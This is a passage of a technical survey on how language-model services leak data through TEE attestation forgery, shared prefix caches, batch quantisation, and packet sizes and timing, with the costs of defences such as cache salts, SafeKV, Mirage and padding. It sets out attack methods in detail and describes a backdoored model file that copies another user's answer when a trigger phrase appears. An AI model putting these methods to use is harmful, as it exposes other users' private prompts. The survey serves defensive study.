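Against AMD, they recovered keys even though the signing code ran in constant time, with no data-dependent branches or addresses. AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the operating system, but it cannot hide signals on the physical bus. Code that resists Spielman and colleagues' attack may therefore still leak to someone with an interposer. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

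### When the attestation is false

A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than a few stolen weights. An attacker who has one can make any computer pass as a genuine TEE. A customer who is fooled then sends prompts, or the key to an encrypted model, to the attacker, who no longer needs a side channel. The attacker can extract the attestation key from a machine they own and use it to impersonate other machines.

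This also undermines GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and presented a valid GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. A language-model application then passed Nvidia's check while running without any TEE protection. The attack worked because no unforgeable link tied the GPU to the processor.

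Intel considers these attacks out of scope. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay when an attacker has physical access, so it did not plan to register a vulnerability. It recommends a cryptographic integrity mode, available on newer Xeon processors, for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the DDR5 attack. AMD also considers the attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to release mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

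Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a large data centre with guards and cameras, where most employees with administrator passwords never touch a server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that TEE.fail requires both physical access and control of the operating system kernel. But an operator who owns the building has both, and some services use TEEs precisely so that customers need not trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain networks that use TEEs this way and let anyone with a valid attestation join.

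Customers can respond by accepting attestations only from processors they know are in a secure building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to check that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre. This restores security, but customers must again trust the data centre's owner, at least to keep intruders away from the hardware.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities. One let the host take over a protected virtual machine completely by making it debuggable while it moved between servers. Intel supplied fixes for all five before they were disclosed in February 2026. The manufacturers promise to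 prevent flaws like these, so customers also need to check that an attestation comes from an updated machine.

### What confidential GPUs cost

Two benchmarks from 2026 had very different results. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, tested the same B200 machine with and without protection. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran tests for Mozilla on one H100 in Google's cloud.

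| Hardware and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | Usually about 1% or less |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |

The table calculates losses as a percentage of normal speed. Wang and colleagues divide by the slower speed in confidential mode, so they report the last two losses as 17.7% and 21.1%. The average wait for the first token increased by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen.

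Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid traced most of the slowdown on a single GPU to communication with the main processor. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. The popular serving program vLLM issued about 185 commands for each decode step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Combining many commands into one avoids most of this delay.

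The largest losses came instead from how the server copies each new token back to the main processor. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy, but in confidential mode the standard software made the GPU wait for the encrypted copy to finish. A patch that handles the copy separately removed nearly all of the loss.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18%. The effect on users depends on how often the GPUs communicate. With eight GPUs and short answers of 256 tokens, the loss was about 14%, because processing the prompt, which requires a lot of communication, took up more of the total time.

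Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity, then measuring the actual workload. That is safer than starting with 1% to 3%, which requires patches and careful configuration. Neither study tested security, and Wang and colleagues ran their protected machine with Secure Boot turned off.

### What the software still has to do

The protection a TEE gives depends on the attacker.

| Attacker | What the TEE prevents | What can still leak |
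|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | Reading the program's memory, even after taking over the operating system | Cache timing |
| Operator with software access only | Reading weights, prompts and answers | Page accesses, instruction counts, the size and timing of transfers to the GPU and, on older AMD processors, repeated values in encrypted memory |
| Operator with physical access | Reading memory directly | Repeated values on the memory bus, attestation keys, and anything a customer sends after a forged attestation |
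| Someone with a probe or antenna | Nothing | Power draw and emissions |
| Ordinary user or network eavesdropper | Nothing | Answers, response times and packet sizes |

A TEE greatly improves the protection of a large model's weights against an operator with only software access. Instead of copying the whole file in minutes, the operator has to infer the weights from side channels. Spielman and colleagues' attack would need about 12 hours to recover 1,200 parameters.

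Users' text needs more care, because a single memory access can identify a word. The software inside the TEE should avoid table lookups on the main processor that depend on the text, and should not skip weights based on which neurons are active. Jo and colleagues reconstructed conversations from the operator's position by observing this skipping. Encryption also does not hide when data is transferred, so if the server copies each token back separately, the operator can probably count the tokens in an answer, as someone with an antenna can.

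## What do shared caches, batches and numerical shortcuts in serving software reveal?

Someone with an ordinary account on a language-model service can learn about other users without a probe or a program on the server. Serving software saves work by reusing one customer's computations for another and by processing several customers' requests together. One person's prompt can therefore change how fast the server answers someone else, or the numbers the model computes to produce that answer. A trusted execution environment does not prevent this, because the sharing happens inside the protected software.

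### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster answer

With prefix caching, a server reuses its KV cache for prompts that begin with the same text. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so the server can skip prefill for the shared opening and start answering sooner. If a prompt differs by a word near the start, the server can't reuse anything stored after that word.

Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how caching a prefix affects the time to the first token on an Nvidia A100 running Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. With a 2,119-token prefix, the first token took 149.6 ms if the server had to process the prefix and 32.8 ms if the prefix was in the cache. With a 1,447-token prefix, the times were 104.1 ms and 38.7 ms.

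If customers share the cache, one of them can learn from a fast reply that somebody has recently sent the same text. Suppose a clinic's prompts all begin "The patient has been diagnosed with", and an attacker wants the next four words. For simplicity, assume the delays from Addagada's simulation, 5 ms for cached text and 50 ms for uncached text. The attacker tries "asthma" and then "diabetes" as the next word, and each reply takes 50 ms. "Epilepsy" gets a reply in 5 ms, so the attacker adds it to the known prefix and starts guessing the word after it.

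If each word is one of 1,000 likely candidates, the attacker needs about 500 guesses per word, or 2,000 for all four, which takes less than two minutes at 50 ms per guess. Guessing all four words at once would mean searching 1,000<sup>4</sup>, or a trillion, combinations, and trying half of them would take about 800 years. For *n* words with *m* candidates each, confirming one word at a time reduces the average number of guesses from about *m<sup>n</sup>*/2 to *nm*/2.

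### How noise and block size raise the cost

Network delays and other people's traffic make cache hits harder to distinguish from misses. Suppose a hit takes 5 ms and a miss takes 50 ms. If the delay varies with a standard deviation of 10 ms, a cut-off halfway between the two misclassifies about 1% of single readings. If the standard deviation is 45 ms, the attacker has to average about 20 readings per guess to reach the same accuracy, because averaging *n* readings reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*.

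A real attacker also has a much smaller timing gap to measure, because one more matching word saves only the time needed to process that word. Addagada's figures for the longer prefix imply roughly 0.06 ms per token.

Repeating a measurement is awkward too, because the server caches the attacker's guesses. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of services that resell access to commercial models, notes that a wrong guess can therefore look correct the second time. The attacker can clear the cache by flooding it with unrelated requests, but this may also remove the victim's text.

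The serving program determines how small a piece the attacker can test. SGLang, a popular open-source program, stores prefixes in a tree and can match any number of tokens. vLLM divides text into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and gives each block a key:

*h*<sub>0</sub> = *H*(tokens in block 0)

*h<sub>j</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, tokens in block *j*)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Each key depends on the one before it, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. An attacker who knows nothing about the next block must guess all 16 tokens together, and Addagada puts the number of possibilities at about 10<sup>83</sup>.

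This protects free text but not requests that follow a fixed template. If a banking app always phrases its requests the same way, the attacker may know every token in the block except an eight-digit account number, which leaves at most 100 million candidates. The attacker needs only one request to check whether the bank has just handled a particular account.

### What the published attacks recovered

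*I Know What You Asked* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack on SGLang. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PromptPeek succeeded 99% of the time for a user's input, 98% for a prompt template and 95% for a whole prompt. The attack needed 148 to 306 requests per token. Addagada describes it as choosing among known candidate prompts, but Chu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both say that it reconstructs text, which fits better with a request count measured per token.

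*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), by Song and colleagues, describes an attack that guesses one token at a time from the response delay. Chu and colleagues report a success rate of 89% for it, at about 113 requests per token, while Addagada reports 100% on vLLM and SGLang. The current version of vLLM that Addagada tested no longer allows the one-token blocks the attack relied on.

Yan and Zhang (2026) make a better comparison in *Mirage* by running three attacks on the same SGLang server. Early Bird had to find the first token of a private term among 467 candidates. InputSnatch, which attacks prompts with a known template, had to find a name and a medical condition from 500 candidates each. OptiLeak had to find a sensitive token among the 10,000 that a language model ranked most likely.

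| Model on the server | Early Bird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

The first two attacks measure delays, so they do badly on a small model that processes text quickly even when it isn't cached. OptiLeak sends up to 50 guesses together and records the order of the answers. SGLang's scheduler serves the request with the longest cached match first, so the correct guess tends to come back early. The attacker does not need to know how long a cache hit normally takes, and a slowdown that affects all the guesses equally does not change their order.

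For the latency tests, Yan and Zhang limited the server to one request at a time, which they say favours the attacker. A busy commercial service would be noisier.

### What happens at commercial services

Many commercial services report how many input tokens came from the cache, because cached tokens cost less. Detecting a cache hit therefore often doesn't require timing the response. The reported count is exact, and network noise does not affect it.

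Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each customer organisation, and Anthropic's own interface keeps one for each workspace within an organisation. This separation can fail when customers use a relay, a company that issues its own accounts and forwards customers' requests to several model providers. If the relay sends everyone's requests through one provider account, the provider treats them all as one customer, and they share a cache.

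Sun and colleagues tested for this with two accounts of their own and four requests:

1. The first account sends a long random text.
2. The second account sends the same text.
3. The first account sends it again.
4. The second account sends a different random text.

If the server reports cached tokens only for the second and third requests, the accounts share a cache. The third request confirms that the server stored the text, and the fourth confirms that the server doesn't report cached tokens for everything.

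Researchers connected five open-source relay programs to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and all five leaked information between customers who shared one. On OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, they found caches shared between accounts for 12 of the 28 model listings tested, which carried 33.7% of the traffic studied. An earlier audit, CacheProbe, had also found shared caches on OpenRouter, but not when customers supplied their own provider keys.

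Confirming a known text is much easier than recovering an unknown one. On one OpenRouter route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted text, but the whole text contained only 16 bits of information, equivalent to choosing among four options for each piece. Confirmation can still be damaging because it can show that a leaked system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to a model) is genuine and in use.

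Providers typically cache only prompts above a minimum length, such as 1,024 tokens, but this offers little protection because coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor place long public instructions before the user's request. All 17 sets of instructions that Sun and colleagues collected were long enough to be cached.

A relay cannot always fix the problem by opening more provider accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers must put some of them in the same workspace. It can instead add a secret label to each customer's prompts after the public instructions, so that only the public part matches between customers. Sun and colleagues estimated from a replay of 5,713 requests that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

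### Giving each user a separate cache

vLLM has a built-in way to separate customers, called a cache salt. The salt *σ* is a secret value that the server mixes into the first key:

*h*<sub>0</sub> = *H*(*σ*, tokens in block 0)

Every later key depends on the first, so the same text gets different keys under different salts. An attacker's guesses can match only text stored under the attacker's own salt. According to Addagada, vLLM, SGLang and the caching program LMCache all calculate keys from the tokens alone, so an operator who wants separation has to supply the salt.

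Addagada reports that salts reduced attack success from 100% to 0%, but both numbers follow from the rules of the simulation. The argument for salts depends on the hash function, because an attacker who doesn't know the salt cannot produce a matching key. Calculating the salt takes about a microsecond.

The main drawback of giving each user a separate cache is that customers can no longer benefit from each other's prompts. The effect depends on how similar the prompts are. Chu and colleagues analysed three sets of prompts and found that between 9% and 63% of the cache could be reused between users. Separate caches increased the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% on the larger Llama-2-70B.

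An operator could keep more of the benefit by adding the salt only where the private part of the prompt begins. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, Addagada estimates a wait of 41.2 ms, which preserves 93% of the time saved by full sharing. He calculated this from his earlier measurements and didn't test it, and vLLM's salt cannot yet start partway through a prompt. He says the change doesn't weaken the defence, but it would leave shared opening instructions open to probing, and he warns elsewhere in the paper that these can contain trade secrets.

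Salts do not work for semantic caches, which store finished answers and return one when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. Two questions remain similar even if the server attaches a different secret to each, so the operator has to search a separate store for each customer. The leak is also larger, because a hit saves the time of generating the whole answer. In Yan and Zhang's tests, an attacker could tell at least 96% of the time which of ten medical topics another user had asked about.

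### Sharing only what seems safe

Chu and colleagues built SafeKV, a version of SGLang that initially keeps each cache block private. Fixed rules detect obvious personal details such as email addresses, a small language model checks for less obvious ones, and the main model reviews uncertain cases. If these checks find nothing sensitive, SafeKV lets other customers reuse the block. *CachePrune*, a 2026 design for vLLM, also excludes sensitive text but selects reusable passages token by token.

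In a multi-turn chat test with Qwen3-235B, full separation increased the wait for the first token by 50%, and SafeKV reduced that increase to 12%. With DeepSeek-R1, the increase fell from 118% to 34%. In more than 94% of the time windows that Chu and colleagues tested, the attacker could not tell cache hits from misses, so a few sensitive passages still leaked. The small model's accuracy fell from about 97% on simple requests to roughly 50% when privacy depended on a longer context.

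SafeKV has a second safeguard for these mistakes. For each shared block, it divides the number of different customers who hit the block by the total number of hits. An attacker who tests a block 100 times from one account produces a ratio of 0.01, and SafeKV makes the block private again. But if the attacker tests it once from each of 100 accounts, the ratio is 1, which looks the same as ordinary popularity.

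### Delaying answers only during an attack

Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps the shared cache but hides the timing difference between hits and misses. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive prefix. The first continuation gets a normal reply. If a second continuation follows quickly, Mirage delays the whole answer to match a slow cache miss. It also shuffles the order of replies to requests sent together, which stops OptiLeak.

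| Defence | Highest attack success in Yan and Zhang's tests | Cost in the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| Salts | 0% | Median wait for the first token about 45% longer on DeepSeek-14B |
| Separate caches | 1.0% | About the same as salts |
| SafeKV | 2.0% | Almost none on public prompts |
| Mirage | 0.4% | Wait within 1.5% of normal on public prompts; 418 ms instead of about 150 ms for a prefix under attack |

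At high load, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as serving with a separate cache for each customer, because the GPU did not have to process the same prefix again for each one.

Yan and Zhang describe Mirage as a provable defence. What they prove is a minimum number of guesses. For an attacker who wants to be certain of the secret, it simplifies to

*k* ≥ *N* + (*H* − *N*)/*δ*

where *H* is now the amount of information in the secret, in bits, *N* is the number of guesses that receive normal replies, and *δ* is the most information that a delayed reply can still leak. From a test with a statistical classifier, they estimated *δ* at about 0.06 bits. A token chosen at random from 128,000 contains about 17 bits, so with one free guess the minimum is 1 + 16/0.06, or about 268 guesses.

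This guarantee is weak. PromptPeek needs between 148 and 306 requests per token with no defence, and words in ordinary text contain far less than 17 bits because they are partly predictable. A better classifier might also find a larger *δ*. The low success rates in the experiments are stronger evidence that Mirage works than the proof is.

Replies may also be slower than the table suggests. Yan and Zhang measured the normal 150 ms reply for a user who asked one question, but a doctor may ask several about the same record. Under the published scoring rule, the second new question would trigger the delay even if it came a few minutes later, because the first still adds to the score.

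Mirage also keeps a separate count for each verified user, so an attacker with many accounts would get an unpenalised guess from each. Anthropic's claim that rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests this threat is realistic. Salts avoid the problem because a new account cannot reach anyone else's cache.

These defences have been little tested in real services. *LLMs in Cloud*, a survey from October 2026, found that none of the cache-sharing and batching systems it reviewed had been tested against these attacks by their developers. Among the attack papers, only KV-Cloak had tested its proposed defence on a large service with many customers. For sensitive prompts, a separate salt for each customer is the safest choice, and most of the lost efficiency can be recovered if customers can safely share cached public instructions.

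### When a neighbour changes your rounding

A server can leak between users even if it caches nothing, because it processes several users' tokens in one batch. The leak comes from dynamic quantisation, in which the server chooses how to round the numbers inside the network while it runs. In the form that leaks, the server finds the largest and smallest numbers in the whole batch and calculates a scale:

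*α* = (largest − smallest)/255

It then rounds every number to a multiple of *α*. If an attacker's numbers run from −1 to 1, the scale *α* is 2/255, and 0.3 becomes 0.298. If another user's request adds a 4 to the batch, *α* rises to 5/255, and the attacker's 0.3 becomes 0.294. The attacker sees a tiny change in the probabilities returned with their own answer.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this in *Quantamination* to recover another user's text as the server generated it. Their attacker shares a batch with the victim and records the probability of the top token at each step. If the model is open, the attacker then replays the same steps on a private copy, trying one candidate for the victim's token after another. The candidate that reproduces the recorded value almost exactly is probably the victim's token. The attacker tries the most likely tokens first and does most of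 the work offline, so the service's operator sees nothing unusual.

The attack recovered between 99.6% and 100% of tokens, but under very favourable conditions. The models had at most 135 million parameters, only two requests shared each batch, and the secret texts had no more than 20 tokens. Foerster and colleagues also left out runs that took longer than four hours. When the attack used a model trained on children's stories to help recover news articles, only 8 of 100 runs finished.

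In a real service, other sources of variation may hide the signal. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenRouter 20 times with randomness turned off, and the probabilities still varied. The paper's original title used the word "leaks" to describe how dynamic quantisation exposes data across the batch. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, also called *Quantamination*, uses "can leak", which matches the evidence better.

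Calculating a separate scale for each token removes the leak completely and can be faster, because the GPU no longer has to compare numbers across the whole batch. Foerster and colleagues found in April 2026 that vLLM and SGLang already did this by default for 8-bit integers, but vLLM used a shared scale by default when it converted a model at launch to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The general-purpose libraries ONNX Runtime and PyTorch also used shared scales by default.

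### Proving that a model keeps users apart

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, presents a way to find such leaks before a model goes into service. A checker gives each user in a batch a number and tracks those numbers through every operation in the network. For each value, it stores only the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced that value.

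For example, adding two values from user 1 gives the pair (1, 1), so the result depends on one user. Finding the largest value across users 1, 2 and 3 gives (1, 3). If the two numbers differ, data from more than one user has mixed, and later operations cannot remove that mark. The model passes if every output has only its own user's number.

Küchler and colleagues ran a checker on 1,680 model files from a collection on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They found leaks between users in 269 files, proved 361 safe, and reached neither result for the other 1,050. The checker works only if it can fix tensor sizes in advance and has a rule for every operation in the model. Each proof covers only the input size that the researchers tested.

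All 269 leaks came from an operation that calculates one quantisation scale for the whole batch. They appear to be unintentional, and Küchler and colleagues say they may be hard to exploit. The files were downloadable, so the count does not show how many running services leak. Still, the check took less than 30 minutes even for the most complex models, and an operator needs to run it only once for each version and input size.

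The checker can also detect deliberate sabotage. Küchler and colleagues altered model files so that a secret phrase in one user's prompt made the model copy another user's answer into its reply. Unlike the rounding attack, this attack gives the attacker the exact text, but the operator must first install the altered file.

Some mixture-of-experts models also let one user's tokens affect how the model handles another's, because their experts select which tokens to accept from the batch. Foerster and colleagues cite an attack by Yona and colleagues (2024) that used this to steal prompts. Separate quantisation scales would not stop this attack.

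### What the pace of an answer reveals

The time between tokens can also reveal information. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Predictable passages arrive in larger groups than surprising ones, so the timing roughly indicates how predictable the text is. An ordinary user sees this pattern only in their own answers, where it can reveal that the operator uses a draft model. Someone who intercepts the connection can see it in the size and timing of packets carrying other people's answers.

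The total response time reveals the length of an answer, because it is the wait for the first token plus all the gaps between later tokens. At 20 ms per token, a 200-token answer takes about four seconds longer than a one-token answer. Cache defences do not hide the length. Chu and colleagues exclude the number of tokens from what they protect, as do Yan and Zhang, and Mirage deliberately leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged.

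### Identifying the machine from its rounding

The batch attack compares probabilities to within one millionth, so the attacker's private copy has to round numbers almost exactly as the server does. Wimbauer and colleagues distinguished an A100 from an H100 by their rounding. Foerster and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, which found that such differences are enough to identify both the hardware and the software reliably.

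An attacker can identify the system behind a service by running the same prompts on several known systems and finding the one whose outputs best match the service's. This doesn't reveal anything about other users by itself, but the attacker learns which system to rent for the private copy. A service that spreads requests over several kinds of GPU is harder to match, because the same prompt may run on a different chip each time.

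## What can an eavesdropper learn from encrypted traffic?

An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café WiFi can record the encrypted packets that pass between a language-model service and a user, without an account with the service or access to its machines. Encryption hides the words in those packets but not their size or when they arrive. Researchers have used size and timing to infer the subject of a conversation and sometimes its wording. The attacks on shared caches also rely on timing, but in those the attacker times replies to their own requests. An eavesdropper's recorded packets contain other people's text and never the model's weights, so the leak mainly threatens users.

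### How packet sizes reveal token lengths

Websites and apps encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. The ciphers that TLS normally uses add a fixed number of bytes, *C*, to each message:

encrypted size = original size + *C*

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading sooner. If each packet contains one token, an eavesdropper can work out the token's length from the packet's size. Packet sizes would reveal little if the server sent the whole answer at once.

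Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts language models, gives an example from its own service. An engineer asked a model about Portugal and recorded the reply. The first packet was 95 bytes long and contained the token "Port", and the second was 93 bytes long and contained "ug". "Port" has four characters and "ug" has two, so the rest of each packet takes up 91 bytes. An eavesdropper can subtract 91 from the size of each later packet to get the length of its token. They can find this number by sending their own request.

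Some services, including ChatGPT in early 2024, instead sent the whole answer so far with every new token. The eavesdropper then subtracts the size of each message from the size of the next.

### Turning lengths into words

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) first showed that token lengths can expose an answer. Lengths alone leave many possibilities. For example, there are almost 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ____ and a ____" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun.

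The researchers therefore trained language models to translate token lengths into text, using about 550,000 answers from GPT-4. A one-character token is almost always a punctuation mark, because even the word "a" normally includes a leading space, so these tokens show roughly where sentences end. One model reconstructs the first sentence, and a second reconstructs each later sentence using the previous one as context.

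In their abstract, the researchers report that they accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Both figures cover only the opening segment of an answer, roughly its first sentence. The researchers scored each reconstruction for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, and counted a score above 0.9 as accurate and one above 0.5 as getting the topic. For entire answers, 5.5% scored above 0.9 and 38% above 0.5.

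The lower threshold is lenient. In one example, the model reconstructed a sentence about alcohol's effect on "liver function" as one about its effect on "sleep patterns", which counted as a success. The eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol but be wrong about the medical problem.

The attack also assumes that the answer is in English, that the service adds no padding and that the eavesdropper knows the assistant's writing style. A model trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers inferred the topic of only 5% of openings. With captured network traffic, success on openings ranged from 53% for chatbots in OpenAI's marketplace to 17.7% for OpenAI's programming interface (API), which sent tokens in pairs. Knowledge of one assistant's style carries over to others, since the model trained on GPT-4's answers also inferred the topic of up to 41% of openings from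 Microsoft's Copilot.

Cloudflare reproduced the results with the researchers' examples, but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. It also noted that an eavesdropper cannot check whether a reconstruction is right.

### Looking for one topic among thousands

An eavesdropper does not need to reconstruct any text to find out who is discussing a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak*, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to detect a single topic, the legality of money laundering, from packet sizes and timing.

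The researchers wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They repeated this for 28 models from 11 providers and tested the classifiers on versions of the question absent from the training data.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The study's main score averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 46% on the study's data. Scores were above 97% for traffic from seventeen models, including the reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They were 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

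These scores come from data in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. In real traffic, the topic would be rare. Suppose an eavesdropper records 1,000,100 conversations, of which 100 are about money laundering, and has a classifier that classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It flags 99 of the 100, but it also flags 1% of the other million, which is 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are about money laundering. Accuracy is a poor measure when the topic is this rare, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

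An eavesdropper can reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases. At the same 10,000-to-1 ratio, McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 models. The classifier would miss four out of five conversations about the topic, but every conversation it flagged would be about that topic.

The 100% precision is much less certain than it sounds. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations for each model, so 100% means the classifier raised no false alarms among them. A single false alarm would have cut the projected precision at 20% recall to 4.5%. The researchers advise caution because the projection goes far beyond their test data. Real traffic would also contain questions about related subjects, such as tax evasion, which could be harder to distinguish from the target topic than random Quora questions.

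However, a determined eavesdropper could do better. The attack became more accurate with more training data, and a government could watch the same person over many conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers about the leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or didn't reply. All the results date from before these changes. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

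### What timing adds

Packet timing can leak information even when packet sizes don't. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) studied speculative decoding and similar shortcuts, which generate predictable text faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long on easy requests as on hard ones. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy requests, such as counting to 100, as on hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers.

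Carlini and Nasr used timing and packet sizes to tell medical questions from programming questions on ChatGPT's website. They were right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, where guessing would give 50%. About half the time, they could also identify which of ten languages an answer was in. Both tests used equal numbers from each category, so the base-rate problem applies to them too.

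Changes to a service can stop a timing attack from working. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. Attacks on Claude 3 remained effective throughout the month.

An attacker who can add text to a user's prompt but can't see the answer can still learn an exact secret from timing. Carlini and Nasr tested this on their own server with a secret number in the prompt. They searched for a yes-or-no question about the number's first digit that the large model could answer but the small draft model could not. The best was "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit?", with the guessed digit in place of X. The draft model always answered "no", so when the right answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft and the next token came late. In 97% of cases, the delay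 revealed whether the guess was right.

*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani and colleagues, 2025) also used the bursts of tokens that speculative decoding produces. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack identified about 70% of conversation topics.

### Why grouping tokens gives limited protection

Many services now put several tokens in one packet, which hides the length of each token but not the number of tokens or their total length. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's API added about 264 bytes of formatting for each token. A packet of 804 bytes therefore contained three tokens with a total length of 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters.

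The researchers collected medical and legal conversations, each set divided into ten topics. From DeepSeek's API traffic, they identified the right topic for 94% of the medical conversations and 89% of the legal ones. For GPT-4o's API, the figures were 73% and 81%.

NetEcho is a system designed to recover whole conversations. It searches the attacker's own recorded conversations for those whose traffic is most similar to the intercepted traffic. A language model uses them as examples to write an answer that fits the observed lengths, and a reasoning model guesses the prompt.

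Zhang, Wu and colleagues report a 95% success rate, but they count a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical conversations followed a template, so they were much alike. Even before reconstruction, the retrieved examples scored 0.86 for answers and 0.94 for prompts on similarity of meaning.

The legal answers are better evidence. On a measure that compares texts character by character, retrieved examples scored 0.42. Reconstruction raised this to 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot, which sent one token per packet, but only to 0.49 for GPT-4o's API, which usually sent two.

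### What the defences cost

Cloudflare defends against this by adding a string of random length to each token's packet. In the seven-token sample it published, the string averages 19 characters, about a fifth the size of the packets in the Portugal example. Users see no difference, and developers don't have to change their programs.

McDonald and Bar Or tested padding and two other defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Carlini and Nasr calculated the overhead of sending tokens at a fixed rate, with an empty packet whenever no token is ready.

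| Defence | Attack score before and after | Extra traffic | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% → 92.9% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% → 94.8% | Not measured | Not measured; the first token must wait for four more |
| Fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% → 93.3% | Total traffic 2 to 3 times normal | Little or none |
| One packet every 10 ms | Not measured | 50% to 300% more | Almost none |
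| One packet every 80 ms | Not measured | Less than 10% more | 4 to 13 ms per token |

A drop of four or five points can greatly reduce an attack's precision when the topic is rare. In the original tests, the attack on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, close to the scores after padding. At 20% recall, its projected precision was 1.5%, so nearly all the users it flagged would have been false positives. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that padding probably makes current attacks impractical, though better classifiers could change this.

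In simulation, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for the majority of models tested. At 20 ms per token, text would appear every 100 ms, a delay few readers would mind. But some services that already grouped tokens were more vulnerable than the simulation suggests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99%.

Sending packets at a fixed rate is the strongest defence against timing attacks, because the gaps between packets no longer depend on the text. The packets must also all be the same size to hide token lengths. An eavesdropper can still see when the stream stops, which reveals roughly how long the answer is. *Whisper Leak* cites a 2024 study by Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie that used the number of tokens to infer the language of a translation. To hide the length, the server would have to keep sending empty packets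 after the answer ends.

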